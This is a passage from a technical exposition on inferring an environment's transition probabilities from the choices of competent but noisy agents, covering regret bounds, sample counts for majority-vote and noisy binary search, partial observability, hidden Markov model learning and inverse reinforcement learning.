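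Isolated failures affect the sum less than the switching point. Suppose a robot is optimal except at threshold 15, where it always turns right. Cifuentes's rule takes the last threshold at which right is at least as likely, so it puts the switching point at 16 and the estimate at 0.775. Nayebi's sum is 8 instead of 7, and the estimate is 0.375. This robot breaks Cifuentes's assumption because its regret at threshold 15 is almost 1, but its average regret over the 21 thresholds is about 0.05. So the switching point suits an agent that is slightly unreliable everywhere, and the sum suits one that is usually right but occasionally fails completely.

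### Noise after the first choice

The softmax calculation assumed that the robot's later moves caused no loss. An agent that randomises its first choice will probably randomise its later ones too, and 20 trials may take hundreds of moves.

The later noise is harmless for these goals, because the robot can always get back to a broken machine and the goals have no deadline. If it reaches a broken machine and does something other than repair it, that doesn't count as a trial. As long as the robot takes every action with positive probability in every state, it will complete the 20 trials with certainty. Each trial succeeds with probability p, however the robot got there.

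Deadlines change this. Suppose each trial takes two moves, one to get back to the machine and one to attempt the repair, and the robot wastes each move with probability 0.2. It would finish in 40 moves if it wasted none. Its probability of finishing in time is more than 99% if the deadline is 60 moves, but only about 9% if the deadline is 45. A robot that wastes no moves always finishes in time, so with the 45-move deadline the noisy robot's regret is about 0.91, even if its first turn is always the right one.

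Irreversible mistakes compound in a similar way. Suppose each trial takes five moves and each move has a 1% chance of wrecking the robot beyond repair. The robot's chance of surviving 20 trials (100 moves) is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so its regret relative to an agent that never wrecks itself is about 0.63. The regret passes ½ after 69 moves.

In both examples, the robot's first turn may still depend on p as clearly as before. But the observer can no longer assume low regret, the assumption that justified inferring p from that turn. The observer might instead compare the robot with the best that an equally clumsy agent could do, but would then have to know how clumsy the robot is.

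### Agents that cannot see the state

In a *partially observable* environment, the agent receives observations that may not reveal the state. Cifuentes's Theorem 3 extends the result to such environments with the same error bound.

The original proof uses a deterministic policy to return to s, but such a policy may not exist when states look alike. Cifuentes gives an example with two indistinguishable states, where reaching a third state requires a different action from each. A deterministic policy that depends only on the current observation takes the same action in both and never reaches the third state, while a policy that picks actions at random reaches it with certainty.

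In the new proof, the agent therefore chooses every move after the marker action uniformly at random and ignores its observations. It still eventually completes all n trials, each of which succeeds with probability p. The best possible chances are again the two binomial tails, and the rest of the argument is unchanged.

Cifuentes acknowledges that this has an odd consequence. Suppose every state produces the same observation, so the agent never learns anything about where it is. If it has low regret on these goals, the theorem implies that its choices still encode the transition probabilities.

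Cifuentes offers three observations that make this less strange. First, moving at random is optimal after the first step, so the agent only has to decide which outcome is likelier for an agent that moves at random, and that depends only on p. Second, the goals refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent that always saw the same thing could be optimal without knowing any transition probabilities. Third, random wandering is optimal only because there is no time penalty, and Cifuentes suggests that adding one might make the theorem false.

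The theorem also doesn't show how a blind agent could become competent. The agent couldn't estimate p from its own trials, because it can't see their outcomes. It would have to be told p, or receive some feedback on which goals it had met. So the result is best understood as a statement about what competence on these goals requires, and it gives little reason to expect such competence from an agent that can't see.

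Goals about observations are closer to what such an agent could learn to pursue. Cifuentes left open what an observer can recover from them, and Nayebi gives a partial answer. Asking the agent to bet on whether some observation will occur isn't enough. In Nayebi's example, a hidden state fixes all future observations from the start, and the likelier of two hidden states has probability r. The best bets are the same for r = 0.6 and r = 0.9, because a yes-or-no bet reveals only which side of ½ the probability lies on.

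The observer can do better by offering a lottery with a known chance of winning as the alternative, as in the engineer search in the first robot example. With K lotteries whose chances are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, the agent's probability of choosing the bet, averaged over the lotteries, estimates the event's probability. Nayebi proves that the mean squared error is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²), where δ̄ is the average regret, even for agents that randomise. With ten lotteries and an average regret of 0.01, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.15. The procedure recovers predictions about observations, which contain less information than a full table of transitions between hidden states.

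Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, also recover the dynamics of observations, in partially observable decision problems (POMDPs). They assume that the environment can be reset, so an observer can recreate a history and question the agent repeatedly from the same point. Their result covers agents that are optimal on a sufficiently rich class of goals. If the observer recreates the agent's situation only approximately, this adds a small, bounded error, and the observer needs far fewer samples.

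### Does randomising spoil the simpler goals?

With the streak goals described earlier, the error for deterministic agents with regret below ½ is of order (log n)/n (Cifuentes's Theorem 4). Each extra success in the robot's streak multiplies the streak's probability by 0.35. A regret of 0.2 lets a deterministic robot ignore a 20% difference between the branches, which is equivalent to only about a fifth of one success. This amount is the same for streaks of any length, so its effect on the estimate shrinks as 1/n. With tails, the band of thresholds that the agent may confuse widens in proportion to √n, so the error shrinks only as 1/√n. The log n factor comes from converting streak lengths back into a probability, which is less precise for rare transitions.

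Cifuentes proves this only for deterministic agents, but a different, short argument extends it to stochastic ones. Suppose the best achievable chance of success is A on the better branch and B on the worse one. If the agent chooses the better branch at most half the time, its chance of success is at most (A + B)/2. Regret of at most δ requires this chance to be at least (1 − δ)A, so B must be at least (1 − 2δ)A. Therefore, if A is more than 1/(1 − 2δ) times B, the agent must choose the better branch more than half the time.

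For a deterministic agent, the corresponding ratio is 1/(1 − δ). An observer can therefore treat the majority choice of a stochastic agent with regret δ as the choice of a deterministic agent with regret 2δ. Any proof for deterministic agents that uses only this comparison also applies to stochastic agents. For streaks, this gives an error of order (log n)/n for stochastic agents with δ below ¼. Cifuentes says the technique probably also works for deterministic agents with higher regret, which would extend the result for stochastic agents to δ up to ½.

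The same substitution in the original theorem gives a bound of √(p(1 − p)/(n(1 − 2δ))) when the observer divides the switching point by n. With 20 trials and δ = 0.2, this bound is 0.138, which is tighter than the 0.232 from Theorem 2. At δ = 0.49 it is 0.754, and Theorem 2 gives the tighter bound.

In the running example, the observer offers 20 failures in a row against k successes in a row:

| Regret δ | Ratio that forces a majority | Possible switching points | Estimates from streaks | Estimates from tails |
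|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 8 or 9 | 0.34 to 0.36 | 0.28 to 0.38 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 7 to 10 | 0.31 to 0.37 | 0.23 to 0.43 |
| 0.49 | 50 | 5 to 12 | 0.26 to 0.41 | 0.13 to 0.53 |

So at equal regret, streak goals determine p more precisely than tail goals, but a noisy agent's regret may differ between the two. The softmax robot with β = 1 responds to differences between chances of success, which are tiny on streak goals. The chance of twenty failures in a row is about 0.00018, and that of twenty successes in a row is less than one in a billion. The robot therefore picks the failures with probability 0.50005, so its regret is almost exactly ½ and the guarantee barely constrains p.

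Whether the result survives depends on how the agent randomises. A robot that chose each branch in proportion to its chance of success would have a regret of at most 0.17 on any either-or goal, including streaks. For the softmax robot, tails are the better test, because one of the two branches always has at least a ½ chance of success and the branches' chances differ enough to affect the robot's choices.

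## How many samples are needed when each reply is one noisy choice?

Algorithm 1, the scan that Richens and colleagues proposed, raises the threshold k one step at a time and stops at the first left turn. That turn marks the switching point if the robot is deterministic, but a robot that randomises may have turned left by chance.

In the running example (p = 0.35, n = 20, switching point 7), a robot that picks the better branch 90% of the time at every threshold is a good agent, with regret of at most 0.1 if its later moves cause no loss. The scan reaches threshold 7 only if the robot makes six correct choices in a row, which has probability 0.9⁶, or 0.53. The other 47% of runs stop too early. One run in ten stops at the first threshold and gives an estimate of 0.025 for p. The average estimate is 0.24, compared with 0.325 from an optimal robot.

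More trials make this worse. With 100 trials, an optimal robot switches at 35, so the scan gets there only if none of the 34 noisy choices before it is a slip. It stops early 97% of the time, and the average estimate is 0.09. The wait for the first slip averages ten choices however long the scan is, so the estimate goes to zero as n grows.

How much damage the slips do depends on where they occur. A softmax robot with choice sensitivity β = 5 has nearly the same maximum regret (0.09), but it slips mostly when the branches are close. Its scan stops at 6 in 27% of runs, which moves the estimate by only 0.05. It stops at 5 or earlier in just 11% of runs.

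Scanning from the other end reverses the bias. If the observer takes one sample at every threshold and looks for the last right turn, as in Cifuentes's rule, the estimate is too high in 77% of runs because the 90% robot makes at least one stray right turn between thresholds 7 and 20. A binary search needs only five samples, but all five are correct 59% of the time, and a mistake on the first, at threshold 10, raises the estimate to 0.525 or more.

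### Repeating each query

The obvious fix is to repeat each query and take a majority vote. Neither Richens and colleagues nor Cifuentes says how many samples this takes. The calculation below combines Cifuentes's inequality with Hoeffding's, a standard bound on how far an average of independent samples is likely to be from its expected value.

Suppose the robot makes one of the two turns with probability at least ½ + η, where η is the *margin*. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that m samples give the wrong majority is at most exp(−2mη²). If the observer puts Q queries and wants every vote to be right except with probability f, it is enough that Q × exp(−2mη²) is at most f. So the number of samples per query is

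m = ln(Q/f) / (2η²).

Low regret guarantees a margin only where the branches differ enough. Cifuentes's lower limit on the probability of the better turn, 1 − δ/2 − δ/(4ε), is at least ½ + η whenever

ε ≥ δ / (2(1 − δ − 2η)).

For δ = 0.2 and η = 0.1, the condition is ε ≥ 0.167, compared with ε ≥ 0.125 without a margin. The margin therefore slightly widens the band of thresholds at which the vote may go either way. In the running example, the wider band still contains only thresholds 6 and 7, and the possible switching points are still 6, 7 and 8.

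In general, the wider band adds a little to the error bound. The observer finds two neighbouring thresholds, with a vote for right at k − 1 and a vote for left at k. If no vote outside the band was wrong, P(X ≤ k) and P(X ≥ k) are both at least (1 − 2δ − 2η) / (2(1 − δ − 2η)). The rest of Cifuentes's proof then holds with L equal to the logarithm of that fraction's inverse. The method requires δ + η to be below ½.

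As with a deterministic agent, a binary search always ends at such a pair, even if the robot's preference flips back and forth inside the band. Cifuentes chooses the last such pair, but any such pair works because the argument depends only on the two votes.

The choice of margin matters a good deal. For δ = 0.2, n = 20, five queries and a 5% risk of failure:

| Margin η | Samples per query | Samples for one transition | Error bound |
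|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 922 | 4,610 | 0.237 |
| 0.1 | 231 | 1,155 | 0.245 |
| 0.2 | 58 | 290 | 0.274 |
| 0.25 | 37 | 185 | 0.312 |

With exact probabilities the bound is 0.232, so a margin of 0.1 loses very little accuracy, but it requires many samples. The observer can do better with a margin of 0.2 and 100 trials instead of 20, which takes 434 samples and lowers the bound to 0.099. Deeper goals add little work for the observer, because doubling n adds only one query. However, the robot's regret must stay below 0.2 on the deeper goals too.

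Hoeffding's inequality is also cautious. A direct binomial calculation shows that about 130 samples would do the work of the 231.

### The cost of a whole environment

For all 2,000 transition probabilities in the world with 20 states and 5 actions, again with δ = 0.2 and η = 0.1 and a 5% risk that any vote outside the band goes wrong, the totals are:

| Trials per goal | Queries | Samples per query | Total samples |
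|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10,000 | 611 | 6.1 million |
| 100 | 14,000 | 628 | 8.8 million |
| 600 | 20,000 | 645 | 12.9 million |

A deterministic agent would need one sample per query, so noise multiplies the number of samples by about 600. Almost all of this increase comes from the margin. Going from 5 queries to 10,000 raises the samples per query only from 231 to 611, because the samples needed per query grow logarithmically with the number of queries.

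Knowing something about the environment can reduce the number of samples needed. In the world that Richens and colleagues tested, each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes, so at least 1,500 of the 2,000 probabilities were zero. An observer who starts each search at threshold 0 can rule out an impossible transition with a single vote. This reduces the total for 20 trials to about 2.6 million, even though each of the other 500 searches now takes six votes.

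For a rough estimate, watching the robot attempt repairs and counting successes takes fewer samples than a binary search. But the error from watching falls as one over the square root of the number of attempts, while the number of samples in a binary search grows only a little faster than the logarithm of n. With n = 20,000, 4,290 samples give an error bound of 0.005, whereas the same number of observed repairs would give a 95% margin of error of about 0.014. The search is more precise because it draws on information already in the robot's policy, which would have to reflect p very accurately to keep regret below 0.2 on goals 40,001 steps deep.

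### The theory of searching with noisy answers

Finding a threshold from unreliable yes-or-no answers is an old problem. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (Gretta and Price, 2023) introduces it with the example of toxicologists looking for the dose that kills half of a population. The paper traces two versions of the problem, with different assumptions about the noise.

In 1974 Marat Burnashev and Kamil Zigangirov studied the version in which every answer is wrong with the same probability. The searcher starts by giving each possible location of the threshold the same weight, asks about the median, and then raises the weights on the side that the answer supports and lowers the others. For the 90% robot, one left turn at threshold 10 multiplies the weight of every switching point up to 10 by 1.8 and the weight of every higher one by 0.2. If an answer is wrong, later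 answers can shift the weight back.

The number of samples follows from information theory. If answers are correct with probability ½ + η, each one carries at most C = 1 − H(½ + η) bits about the threshold, where H is the binary entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the answer is. According to Gretta and Price, the method of Burnashev and Zigangirov needs on average at most

[log₂ M + log₂(1/f) + log₂((1 + 2η)/(1 − 2η))] / C

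samples to find one of M possible locations with failure chance f. For the running example, with 21 possible switching points and a 5% risk, this comes to 22 samples if the answers are correct 90% of the time and 320 if they are correct 60% of the time. Majority voting can nearly match the first number. If the observer knows that the robot is right 90% of the time, five samples at each of five thresholds are enough, which makes 25.

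The fixed noise rate is unrealistic for an agent like the robot, whose choices are clearer at some thresholds than at others. Richard Karp and Robert Kleinberg introduced a more suitable model in 2007. It has a row of coins, sorted from lowest to highest by their unknown chances of heads, and the task is to find a place where the chance crosses a target, to within a tolerance. For the robot, the coins are the thresholds, heads is a left turn, the target is ½ and the tolerance is η. *Learning with Comparison Feedback* (2021) recounts that simple repetition solves this with on the order of (log M × log log M)/η² samples. Karp and Kleinberg gave two algorithms that need only on the order of (log M)/η², and proved that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

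The constants are enormous. Gretta and Price estimate that the better of the two algorithms would outperform simple repetition only with more than 2^(e³¹) coins, a number with trillions of digits. In their tests with 1,000 coins and a tolerance of 0.1, the worse algorithm needed over 2.9 million samples, while the other methods needed fewer than 6,000.

Gretta and Price's algorithm uses about (log₂ M)/C samples plus smaller terms, and they prove that the main term can't be improved. It starts with the same reweighting scheme as Burnashev and Zigangirov's. When many coins are close to the target, that scheme may never settle on one, but Gretta and Price show that a good share of its queries still go to acceptable coins. They therefore sort the list of queried coins, pick a few at even spacing, and test those more carefully. With a billion coins, repetition needed 2.3 times as many samples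 as this algorithm, but the algorithm's advantage appeared only above about 1,000 coins. An observer with 20 or 600 thresholds therefore loses little by repeating each query and taking a majority vote.

These results carry over only partly to agents. Karp and Kleinberg's model requires the probabilities to be sorted. A softmax robot meets this condition because "at most k" becomes steadily more attractive as k rises. A low-regret robot in general may not, but majority voting doesn't need it to. The hardest cases in the lower bounds have a margin of just η at every threshold, but a robot with δ = 0.2 can't be that noisy everywhere, because far from the median it has to choose the better branch almost 80% of the time or more. An observer who adapts the number of samples to the replies can therefore skip most of the samples there.

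### Why near ties are expensive but harmless

One way to adapt is to keep sampling until one answer has a convincing lead. Frazier, Henderson and Waeber (2016) build such a test into the search method in *Probabilistic bisection converges almost as quickly as stochastic approximation*. After m samples, the test stops if one answer leads the other by at least √(2m(ln(m + 1) − ln γ)), and the chance that it picks the wrong answer is at most γ/2. With that bound set to 1%, the test typically stops after about 23 samples if the robot's choices split 90 to 10, and after about 507 if they split 60 to 40. The fixed vote takes 231 samples in both cases.

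The boundary has to rise with m because the observer checks the results after every sample. An observer who stopped as soon as left was ahead would eventually stop even if each choice were a fair coin flip.

The number of samples needed grows without limit as the probability of each choice approaches 50%. Frazier and colleagues note that the expected length of such a test grows at least as fast as one over the square of the gap between the probability and ½. For a robot that turns left 51% of the time, the formula for majority votes gives about 23,000 samples for a 1% error rate, and for 50.1% it gives 2.3 million. If the robot turns left exactly half the time, the test may never stop.

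The same rate limits how precisely a search can locate a crossing point on a continuous scale. Frazier and colleagues consider a search whose answers become less reliable as it nears the crossing point. The distance to that point shrinks exponentially with the number of points tested, but each test needs more samples than the last, so the error falls only at a rate arbitrarily close to 1/√T, where T is the total number of samples. *Accelerated Algorithms for Stochastic Monotone Inclusions with Fixed Queries* (2026) gives a similar lower bound. If there are M possible locations and each answer beats chance by only 1/(8M), a search that succeeds three times in four needs on the order of M² log M answers.

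The observer never has to resolve a near tie. If a low-regret robot turns left 51% of the time at threshold 6, the two branches must have similar chances, so the search result will stay within the error bound whichever way the majority goes. The observer can therefore take a fixed number of samples and accept the majority, or use the sequential test with a cap on its length.

Precision about near ties would matter if we used the choice frequencies themselves, and not just which turn is more common.

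### When the probabilities are visible

If the observer can read the agent's choice probabilities, one query replaces hundreds of samples. The running example takes five readings instead of 1,155 samples, and the whole environment takes 10,000 readings instead of 6.1 million samples. The observer no longer needs a margin, so the error bound returns to Cifuentes's 0.232. The readings can be imprecise as long as they show which turn is more likely. If a language model's interface lists only the most likely tokens, the observer needs just one of the two answers to appear on the list.

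Models that reason before they answer fall between the two cases, because the visible probabilities depend on the reasoning that came before. Instead of counting final answers, the observer can sample several pieces of reasoning and average the answer probabilities that follow each one. This average is never noisier than the count. A few samples are enough if the reasoning usually leaves the answer open. But if the reasoning almost always reaches a conclusion, the probabilities that follow are all close to 0 or 1, and averaging them is hardly better than counting.

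### When samples are not independent

Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the samples are independent. A system violates this most clearly when it responds to a repeated query with a stored answer or reuses the same random seed, because two hundred copies of one choice then count as only one sample. In the 2026 lower bound just mentioned, the searcher may look up the same draw any number of times, but the repeats add no information.

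Partial dependence is harder to notice. Suppose the observer takes all the samples in one session, and something about the session, such as the wording of an instruction, shifts the robot's choice probabilities a little. If any two samples in the session have correlation ρ, then m samples are worth about m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.05, the 231 samples are worth about 18 independent ones, and no number of samples from that session is worth more than 20. The observer would do better to spread the samples over many sessions.

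The search can also create dependence, since the observer chooses each threshold based on earlier replies. *Noisy searching* (Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański, 2021) identifies this problem in a published proof about noisy binary search. The proof selected queries whose positions fell in a certain range and treated their answers as independent coin flips. But a query's position depended on earlier answers, so the selection was biased. The calculation for majority votes avoids the problem by taking fresh samples at each threshold. Whatever the earlier replies were, the next vote is wrong with probability at most exp(−2mη²), so the probability of any wrong vote is at most the sum of these bounds. An observer who pools the samples afterwards, for example by combining all replies from thresholds 5 to 8, can't rely on the same argument.

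### When the agent remembers

If the robot remembers earlier queries, its reply to a repeated goal may come from a different distribution. It might repeat its first answer to stay consistent. The 90% robot would then give the same wrong answer every time at one threshold in ten, and more samples would not reveal the error. The robot might instead alternate between the two turns, or learn from the trials if the observer lets it carry them out.

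Majority voting can still work when the robot has memory, but it needs a stronger assumption about competence. Suppose the robot has low regret on each goal whatever has happened before. Then at every threshold outside the band, each new choice is right with probability at least ½ + η given all the earlier ones. A majority of right choices is therefore at least as likely as with independent samples, so the same m is enough. (This argument is not in the papers either.) The robot that repeats its mistakes violates the assumption, because once it has made a wrong turn at a clear threshold, it is certain to make it again, and its regret in that situation is close to 1.

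The usual remedy is to reset the agent before each sample. For a language model, opening a new conversation can be enough if the service keeps no memory between conversations. A physical robot that has been running for months may be impossible to reset. For answers that don't behave like random draws, *Learning with Comparison Feedback* replaces the random source with an adversary, so the observer can't assume a fixed choice probability.

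### Learning a whole sequence model from queries

With the procedures so far, we ask the agent about one choice at a time. In related work, Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2023, *Learning Hidden Markov Models Using Conditional Samples*) study how many queries it takes to learn everything a sequence model might output when that model is a *hidden Markov model*, which generates a sequence of observations from a chain of unobserved states. At each step the model emits an observation that depends on the current state, then moves to a new state at random.

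Learning such a model from its ordinary output can be extremely hard. In one hard case, the model generates random bits and then a final bit that shows whether the number of ones in some secret set of positions is odd or even. The final bit is flipped with some probability. Researchers widely believe that no efficient algorithm can find the secret set from examples. But the problem becomes easy if the learner may choose the beginning of the sequence and sample what follows. The learner sets one bit to 1 and the rest to 0, and the final bit is then usually 1 if that position belongs to the set and usually 0 if it doesn't. To correct for the noise, the learner repeats this several times for each position and takes the majority result. For 100 positions and a 10% chance of a flip, 11 samples per position, or 1,100 in all, are enough to find the whole set with at least 95% probability.

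Kakade and colleagues generalise this to distributions of low *rank*. The rank is that of a table with a row for every possible continuation and a column for every possible beginning, where each entry is the probability of the continuation given the beginning. The table is very large, but for a hidden Markov model with S hidden states its rank is at most S, so every column is a weighted combination of the same S or fewer columns. A learner who finds such a set of columns can work out the others.

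They prove two results, which assume different kinds of access:

| Access | Which models | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Exact probability of any continuation given any beginning, plus ordinary samples | Any low-rank distribution over binary sequences | Polynomial in the rank, the length and the desired accuracy |
| Samples of continuations given any beginning | Low-rank distributions with high "fidelity" | Polynomial in the same quantities, the number of possible observations and 1/fidelity |

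*Fidelity* is a property of the distribution that limits how much sampling errors grow as the learner combines columns. For some hidden Markov models, fidelity is exponentially small, which makes the second guarantee useless. So samples can again replace exact probabilities, but with an extra condition, much as the observer of the robot needs a margin.

Kakade and colleagues left open whether samples alone are enough for every low-rank distribution. In 2024 Allen Liu and Ankur Moitra showed that they are, with an efficient algorithm that doesn't depend on fidelity. Real language models need not have low rank in this sense. In 2025 Noah Golowich, Allen Liu and Abhishek Shetty reported that a similar table of *logits*, the scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities, is close to low rank for a wide range of modern language models. They also gave an efficient algorithm for learning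 any model with approximately low logit rank, but it assumes that the learner can query the logits themselves.

All of these methods recover the model's output distribution. If the model is an agent, that distribution is its policy. To obtain any transition probabilities, the observer would still have to give the learned copy either-or goals. The copy would be easy to question because the observer could reset it at will and read its probabilities exactly. But Kakade and colleagues measure accuracy by the total difference between the copy's and the original's distributions over whole sequences. A copy can do very well by that measure and still be wrong about a text that the original would almost never produce, and a prompt that asks a robot to turn left or right before 20 repairs may well be one.

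## Can choice frequencies reveal more than noiseless choices?

So far the observer has used choice frequencies only to find out which branch the agent prefers, but they can also show how strongly the agent prefers it. A robot that always takes the better option behaves the same whether that option is slightly better or far better. If a robot makes more mistakes when the options are close in value, its error rate measures the gap between them.

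### From a frequency to a probability

The simplest either-or goal involves a single repair attempt. One branch requires the repair to succeed, which has chance p, and the other requires it to fail. A robot that never randomises picks the branch with the likelier outcome, so its choice shows only whether p is above or below ½.

Now suppose the robot follows the softmax model with choice sensitivity β. The branches' chances differ by p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so the robot bets on success with probability

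q = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(2p − 1))).

The log-odds of q, logit(q) = ln(q/(1 − q)), undo the softmax function and equal β(2p − 1). Therefore

p = ½ + logit(q) / (2β).

An observer who knows β can estimate q from m samples and calculate p. The sampling error in q is about √(q(1 − q)/m), and a small error in q becomes an error 1/(q(1 − q)) times as large in the log-odds. So the standard error of the estimate of p is

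1 / (2β√(m q(1 − q))).

For p = 0.3 and 1,000 samples:

| Choice sensitivity β | Expected bets on success | Standard error of p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 401 | 0.032 |
| 4 | 168 | 0.011 |
| 6 | 83 | 0.0095 |
| 10 | 18 | 0.012 |
| 20 | 0.3 | often no estimate |

Estimating p by counting successes in 1,000 repair attempts would give a standard error of 0.014. The robot's choices can give a more precise estimate because the robot in this example already knows p exactly.

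At β = 20, about seven in ten runs contain no bet on success, and the formula then gives no finite estimate. The observer can still conclude that q is probably below 0.003, which would mean p is below about 0.36.

A higher β makes the choice probabilities respond more to p, but it also makes the robot pick the worse branch less often, and the observer has to see that choice a few times to measure its frequency. The best compromise for this query is to set β so that β × |2p − 1| is about 2.4, so the robot picks the worse branch about 8% of the time. For p = 0.3, that means β = 6, which gives the robot a regret of just under 5%.

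### Better queries remove the advantage

Moderate noise is best only because the query is fixed. Suppose the observer can offer a lottery with a known chance c as the alternative to a successful repair. If the observer gradually moves c towards p, most samples come from near ties, where even a very sensitive robot makes both choices often. The standard error after m samples is then close to 2/(β√m), so less noise is always better. With 1,000 samples, the standard error is 0.016 at β = 4, 0.003 at β = 20 and 0.0006 at β = 100.

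If the robot is noiseless, ten replies in a binary search confine p to an interval about 0.001 wide. This is far more precise than the estimate from 1,000 noisy replies to the original query.

The difference is in how much information each reply adds. A choice between two options carries at most one bit. A noiseless robot's first reply to a query may carry a full bit, but repeating the query adds nothing. A noisy robot's reply carries less than one bit, but the observer keeps learning by repeating the query. So noise helps an observer who has to keep asking the same question, but hurts one who can ask a better question each time.

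Either-or goals with many trials can replace the lotteries. With 1,000 trials, ten noiseless replies again determine p to within about 0.001, but the goals have a depth of 2,001. Noisy choices still reveal more than noiseless ones if the robot is competent only on shallow goals and the observer cannot offer lotteries.

One-step goals are the extreme case, since noiseless choices on them don't determine any transition probability. A softmax robot's choice frequencies reveal more. With β = 10, the robot repairs 73% of the time if repairing and waiting succeed with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, but 52% of the time if the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.01. Probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 also give 73%, because the frequency depends only on the difference. With 20 states and 5 actions, the observer could recover every difference between actions' transition probabilities, but 19 free parameters per state,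 or 380 of the environment's 1,900, would remain undetermined.

### The price of using frequencies

All these estimates depend on knowing β. Suppose the true β is 4 but the observer believes it is 8. With p = 0.3, the robot bets on success 16.8% of the time, so the log-odds are −1.6 and the observer estimates p as ½ − 1.6/16 = 0.4. More samples make the observer more confident in this wrong estimate. Assuming twice the true β halves the estimate's distance from ½, and assuming half the true β doubles it.

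The switching point doesn't have this weakness, since it is the same for every positive β. An observer who can vary a lottery's chance c can measure both p and β. The robot chooses each option equally often when c = p, and how steeply its choice frequencies change around that point gives β.

A constant bias towards one label, which language models often have, can move the switching point. In the running example (p = 0.35, n = 20), an unbiased robot switches at 7. Adding a bias of 0.5 to the log-odds of turning left multiplies the odds by about 1.65, and with β = 1 the robot then switches at 6. With a bias of 1, it favours left at every threshold and never switches. With β = 10, a bias of 1 leaves the switching point at 7 because the difference between the branches outweighs it.

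The observer can remove this kind of bias by posing each query twice, with the labels swapped the second time. The bias raises a branch's log-odds in one version and lowers them by the same amount in the other, so the average of the two is correct.

Exchanging labels doesn't help if the robot cares more about one outcome than the other. Suppose p is 0.4, but the robot values winning through a successful repair twice as much as winning through a failed one. It compares 2 × 0.4 with 0.6 and bets on success, so the observer wrongly concludes that p is above ½. This happens with both noiseless and noisy robots. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, describes a long-standing problem in economics: ordinary choices can't identify people's beliefs about an event unless we assume that they value a prize equally whether or not the event occurs. Tsakas suggests eliciting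 beliefs about a proxy in which the person has no stake once the event is settled. Extraction avoids the problem through its competence assumption, since a robot that cares about how it wins may have too much regret to satisfy it.

### How much does one noiseless policy reveal?

Each query above concerns one transition. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculated in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* that an observer learns exactly n log₂ m bits about a whole environment from a single deterministic policy that is optimal for a single reward, where n is now the number of states and m is the number of actions.

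The observer starts with a uniform distribution over all possible environments. There are mⁿ deterministic policies that depend only on the current state. In almost every environment exactly one of them is optimal, since a tie would require real numbers to coincide exactly. Each policy is optimal in an equal share of the environments, because swapping the effects of two actions in a state turns an environment where one policy is optimal into one where the policy with those actions swapped is optimal. Learning which policy is optimal therefore shrinks the set of possible environments to 1/mⁿ of its original volume.

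For 20 states and 5 actions, this comes to 20 × log₂ 5, or about 46 bits. The environment has 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 free parameters, and specifying each to three decimal places would take about 19,000 bits. The result holds for any non-constant reward that depends only on the state, whether the agent discounts future rewards, averages them over time or, under a mild condition, adds them up over a fixed number of steps.

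Harwood and colleagues leave stochastic policies to future work. Bits may be the wrong measure of what such policies reveal. A softmax policy in this environment consists of 80 free numbers that vary continuously with the transition probabilities. An observer who knew β, the reward and those 80 numbers exactly would have infinitely many bits of information, because a real number has infinitely many digits. But the observer would have only 80 equations for 1,900 unknowns, so at least 1,820 dimensions would remain undetermined.

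### More goals, still without noise

Seeing the agent pursue more goals fills this gap better than noise does. Batra (2026), in *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, studied what an observer can learn from seeing only the agent's optimal actions for every reward of a certain type.

Noiseless choices can reveal more than rankings if the observer can vary the reward. Suppose the robot prefers waiting to repairing. The observer adds a bonus for repairing and raises it until the robot switches. The bonus at the switch equals the difference in value between the two actions. Batra proved that when the reward can be any function of the state and action, optimal actions determine all such differences.

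Even this doesn't determine the transition probabilities. If they are all positive, an n(n − 1)-dimensional family of other environments nearby gives the same optimal actions for every reward of this type. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is 380 of the 1,900 dimensions. The following invented example uses Batra's formula, for a robot that counts each reward 0.8 times as much for every step of delay:

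| State of the machine and action | Chance it works next, world A | Chance it works next, world B |
|---|---|---|
| Working, maintain | 0.525 | 0.50 |
| Working, ignore | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Broken, repair | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Broken, wait | 0.22 | 0.30 |

The choice of action affects the next state more in world B. Maintaining raises the chance of a working machine by 0.25, compared with 0.225 in world A, and repairing raises it by 0.20, compared with 0.18. But a working machine gives less of a lasting advantage in world B, so the difference in value between a working and a broken machine is only 0.9 times what it is in world A. The two effects cancel exactly, whatever the rewards are. The robot's optimal actions are therefore the same in both worlds, even though a repair succeeds 40% of the time in one and 50% in the other.

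Noise wouldn't help here, because the differences in value are the same in both worlds, so a softmax robot would also have the same choice probabilities in both. A reward that depends on the next state does help. Batra proved that the optimal actions for all such rewards determine the transition probabilities of every action in any state where the agent has a choice. The observer can reward the robot for repairs that succeed and penalize it for repairs that fail, which tests p directly. Either-or goals help for a similar reason, since they also depend on where the action leads.

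### When the observer doesn't know what the agent wants

Economists who study *dynamic discrete choice* observe people making a series of choices, such as whether to work each year, and usually don't know those people's rewards. In their models, as Rawat and Rust explain, people always choose the option that is best for them at the time. But each option's value includes a random component that only the person choosing can see, so the choices look random to the analyst. If the random components follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities are exactly softmax. The larger the random components, the lower the choice sensitivity β.

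In 1993 Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller showed how to work backwards from such probabilities. In the softmax case, the log of the ratio between two actions' probabilities equals β times the difference between their values. The formula for p above is a simple instance of this inversion, which gives only differences in value.

If the rewards, the weight on future rewards and the beliefs about where actions lead are all unknown, these differences aren't enough to tell them apart. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that a softmax agent with β = 1 reproduces the observed behaviour exactly if its reward for each action is the log of that action's probability under that behaviour. The value of every state is then zero, so where an action leads makes no difference, and any transition probabilities fit the data. *Your Policy Is Secretly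 a Harness* (2026) proves more generally that, for any softmax policy and any transition probabilities, some reward makes the policy optimal.

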